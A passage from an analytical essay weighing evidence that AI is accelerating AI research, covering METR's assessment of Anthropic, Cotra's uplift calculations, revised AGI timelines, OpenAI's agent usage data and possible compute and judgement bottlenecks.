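METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons behind the 80%, so it is the hardest number in the assessment to check. It is also one of the most important, because a speedup that comes from AI should grow as the models improve, while one that came from an unusually good year for new training methods could fade.

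METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that was about to stop the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company crosses it when progress runs, or is expected to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but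 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Why twice the progress may need ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the finding is more important than it sounds, because AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

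The first step goes from overall progress to algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth in effective compute:

algorithm speedup = s + (s − 1) × c ÷ a

Here *s* is the overall speedup, and *c* and *a* are the orders of magnitude that compute and algorithms used to add each year. To double overall progress, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain.

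The second step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If the supply of chips grows only at its usual rate, the labour needed rises with the square of the desired speedup. Improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

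In the third step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the labour uplift needed today may be about tenfold, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible.

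The next table applies the first two steps to METR's range, on the assumptions that AI causes 80% of the added speed in each case and that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally.

| Overall progress | Part due to AI | Algorithms | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 17.6 times |

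Because the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, moderate uncertainty about progress becomes eightfold uncertainty about labour. The labour estimate also depends on how fast algorithms were improving before the acceleration. If Gundlach is right that efficiency improved only 1.6-fold a year while compute grew fivefold, doubling the overall rate of progress would require algorithms to improve 5.4 times as fast and would take 29 times the labour. Either the acceleration is smaller than METR believes, or Gundlach's low estimate misses much of what researchers contribute, such as better data and post-training.

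A tenfold uplift here means working ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many people. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, and she doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, surprisingly close to her figure of ten. The surveys discussed earlier gave 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. If all three figures are comparable, the speed added by AI (the uplift minus one) rose from 3 to 11 in roughly half a year, doubling every three to four months. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the uplift for software engineers was only 2.

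Cotra then writes that if the gains compound and nothing gets in the way, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days after METR's assessment, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues revised their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

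They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
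| Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first row is the most informative for a sceptic, because it doesn't assume that AI will speed research up any further. If progress continues at the pace of the past year, the method gives a date in 2027. But most of the rows use data from one company, and the forecasters say that METR's assessment influenced them more than anything else. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early.

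The last row deserves the least weight. In August, the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be sped up by at least 1.7 times in November. The forecast in that row uses only the simulations that reached this speed, a small and unusual group that may have reached it for reasons that don't apply to the real world. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

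The low probability that the model gave this result is evidence against the model and, to some extent, against the result. If overall progress is 1.3 times the old rate, near the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution is a factor of only about 1.24, and the August model needs much less revision. Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

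All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but by then leaders of both companies had argued for a slower pace. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that no laboratory understood alignment well enough to continue at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slower pace in an essay on 12 September.

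Partial restrictions may have little effect on the overall pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research systems in August. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

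OpenAI published its own measurements in September. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Until June, total agent time had been less than total human time. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

These numbers measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than activity. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times the human labour alone. But agents work in parallel, and in the AI Futures Model a hundred times as many coders work only ten times as fast. By that rule, 4.1 times the labour would speed the work up about twofold. An agent's workday could be worth much more or less than a person's, so this estimate is too uncertain to confirm or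 refute a tenfold uplift.

People still contributed to some of the agents' successful work. Success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths, but more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. But agents had become so good at fixing problems with research systems that one support team stopped its office hours.

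Newer figures from November are just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. A company can save a lot of time with such agents and still depend on its engineers for the hardest parts.

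OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, later than most of the AI Futures Project's dates, though the two organizations' milestones may not require the same abilities.

### Self-reports and lines of code

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools have improved a lot since then, and a slowdown today seems implausible, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

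Critics had already questioned Anthropic's surveys before anyone reported the figure of 12. Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* exactly what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options of a survey in which staff judged what an Anthropic model could do. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

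Cotra derives her estimate of ten from growth in benchmark scores rather than from surveys, which makes its closeness to the staff's figure of 12 more interesting. The agreement still isn't strong confirmation, because her estimate could easily be 5 or 20 and the staff's figure could be inflated severalfold.

Thomas Kwa's third source of evidence was the amount of code that people at Anthropic produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, which also includes choosing questions, reading, and interpreting results. Kwa assumed that coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and that AI helped with nothing else. If coding and the other work matter equally, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output.

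The estimated overall gain stays between 2.7 and 2.9 whether extra code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers move time away from coding, and coding must have become about 23 times as fast to explain the eightfold increase. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and coding need only have become about five times as fast.

Kwa's result depends more on how much the extra code is worth. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. If its programs are 1.8 times as long, the gain falls from 2.8 to 2.1, and if half of the remaining code did little for research, it falls to about 1.5. Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to Kwa's central estimate, an uplift of 2.5, gives algorithmic progress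 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's range.

That is well short of a doubling, but the estimates cover different periods. The code dates from April to June, before staff had the internal models they were using in October, and Kwa left out any help with planning or analysis. The overall speedup could have been about 1.3 in spring and nearly 2 by autumn. That would be a recent, steep acceleration, roughly the pattern the AI Futures Project assumed when it required 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November.

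A strict bottleneck outside coding would limit the gains much more. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers spent half their time on each, even instant coding could only double their output. Kwa replies that code output could then never have more than doubled either. This is a good reply as long as researchers write code because it advances their research, but it fails to the extent that they write it because coding has become easy.

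### Whether experiments will hold research back

Experiment compute is the other possible bottleneck. Faster researchers think of more experiments, but the supply of chips to run them grows no faster than before. Under Cotra's square-root formula, research can still speed up without limit, but with diminishing returns. Ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the output, and a hundred times the labour gives 10 times the output. Under a stricter formula, output levels off however much labour AI adds.

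In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that a doubling of progress from extra labour already rules out the strictest versions of this view, which some economists hold. It doesn't rule out a limit that takes effect later, which he always considered the most plausible version. He also raises the possibility that many better algorithms only show their benefits in larger training runs, in which case researchers would have to wait for bigger computers to find them, however fast they worked. METR found no approaching bottleneck, which is evidence against both limits, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

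OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot. People outside the company can't tell how many of the extra experiments were due to agents and how many to the additional chips.

Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will fully automate AI research soon, because it is better at research than he had realised and improving faster. He is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating after that, since this would require the whole feedback loop to stay strong despite a limited supply of chips. Some of the past year's speed also came from progress being easier than expected, for instance in reinforcement learning.

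For the remaining distance to general AI, the first conclusion may be enough. In the table at the start of this section, five years of work take 30 months at a constant doubled pace, and the compounding that Davidson doubts saves 13 months. With 20 years of work left, it saves seven years. The more work someone thinks remains, the more their predicted date for general AI depends on whether the acceleration continues.

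### Checkable work and open-ended work

METR measured progress on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and it says that how this progress relates to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who are starting a research organisation to study what limits AI's effects, think AI is advancing far faster on tasks with verifiable answers than on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and treat recursive self-improvement as a real possibility that needs evidence. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve.

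The companies' accounts support the point about open-ended tasks. Anthropic writes that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. OpenAI's researchers still delegate very little planning to their agents. If the success of research depends on choosing what to investigate, people will remain necessary until AI's judgement improves, and their share of the work will limit the pace of research as AI takes over the rest.

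One reply is that AI research is unusually easy to check. Researchers can train a small model with a new method and measure whether it beats the old one, so a system with mediocre judgement could try a thousand ideas and keep the few that work. Chips limit this approach, because each trial uses compute and a system with mediocre judgement needs more trials. Another reply is that judgement may also be improving, and that a doubling measured only on gradable tasks can't show whether it is.

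Kapoor and his colleagues' claim about organisations concerns the adoption of AI rather than the distance to AGI. Hospitals, courts and companies could take decades to reorganise around AI that already matches experts, but AGI would still have arrived by any definition based on ability. Their claim about open-ended tasks does affect the distance. Suppose five years of work remain at the old pace, half of it on checkable abilities and half on open-ended ones, and only the checkable half goes twice as fast. If developers have to do one half after the other, the total falls from 60 months to 45, compared with 30 if all the work went twice as fast. If they can work on both at once, speeding up the checkable half doesn't bring the date forward, because the open-ended half still takes as long as before.
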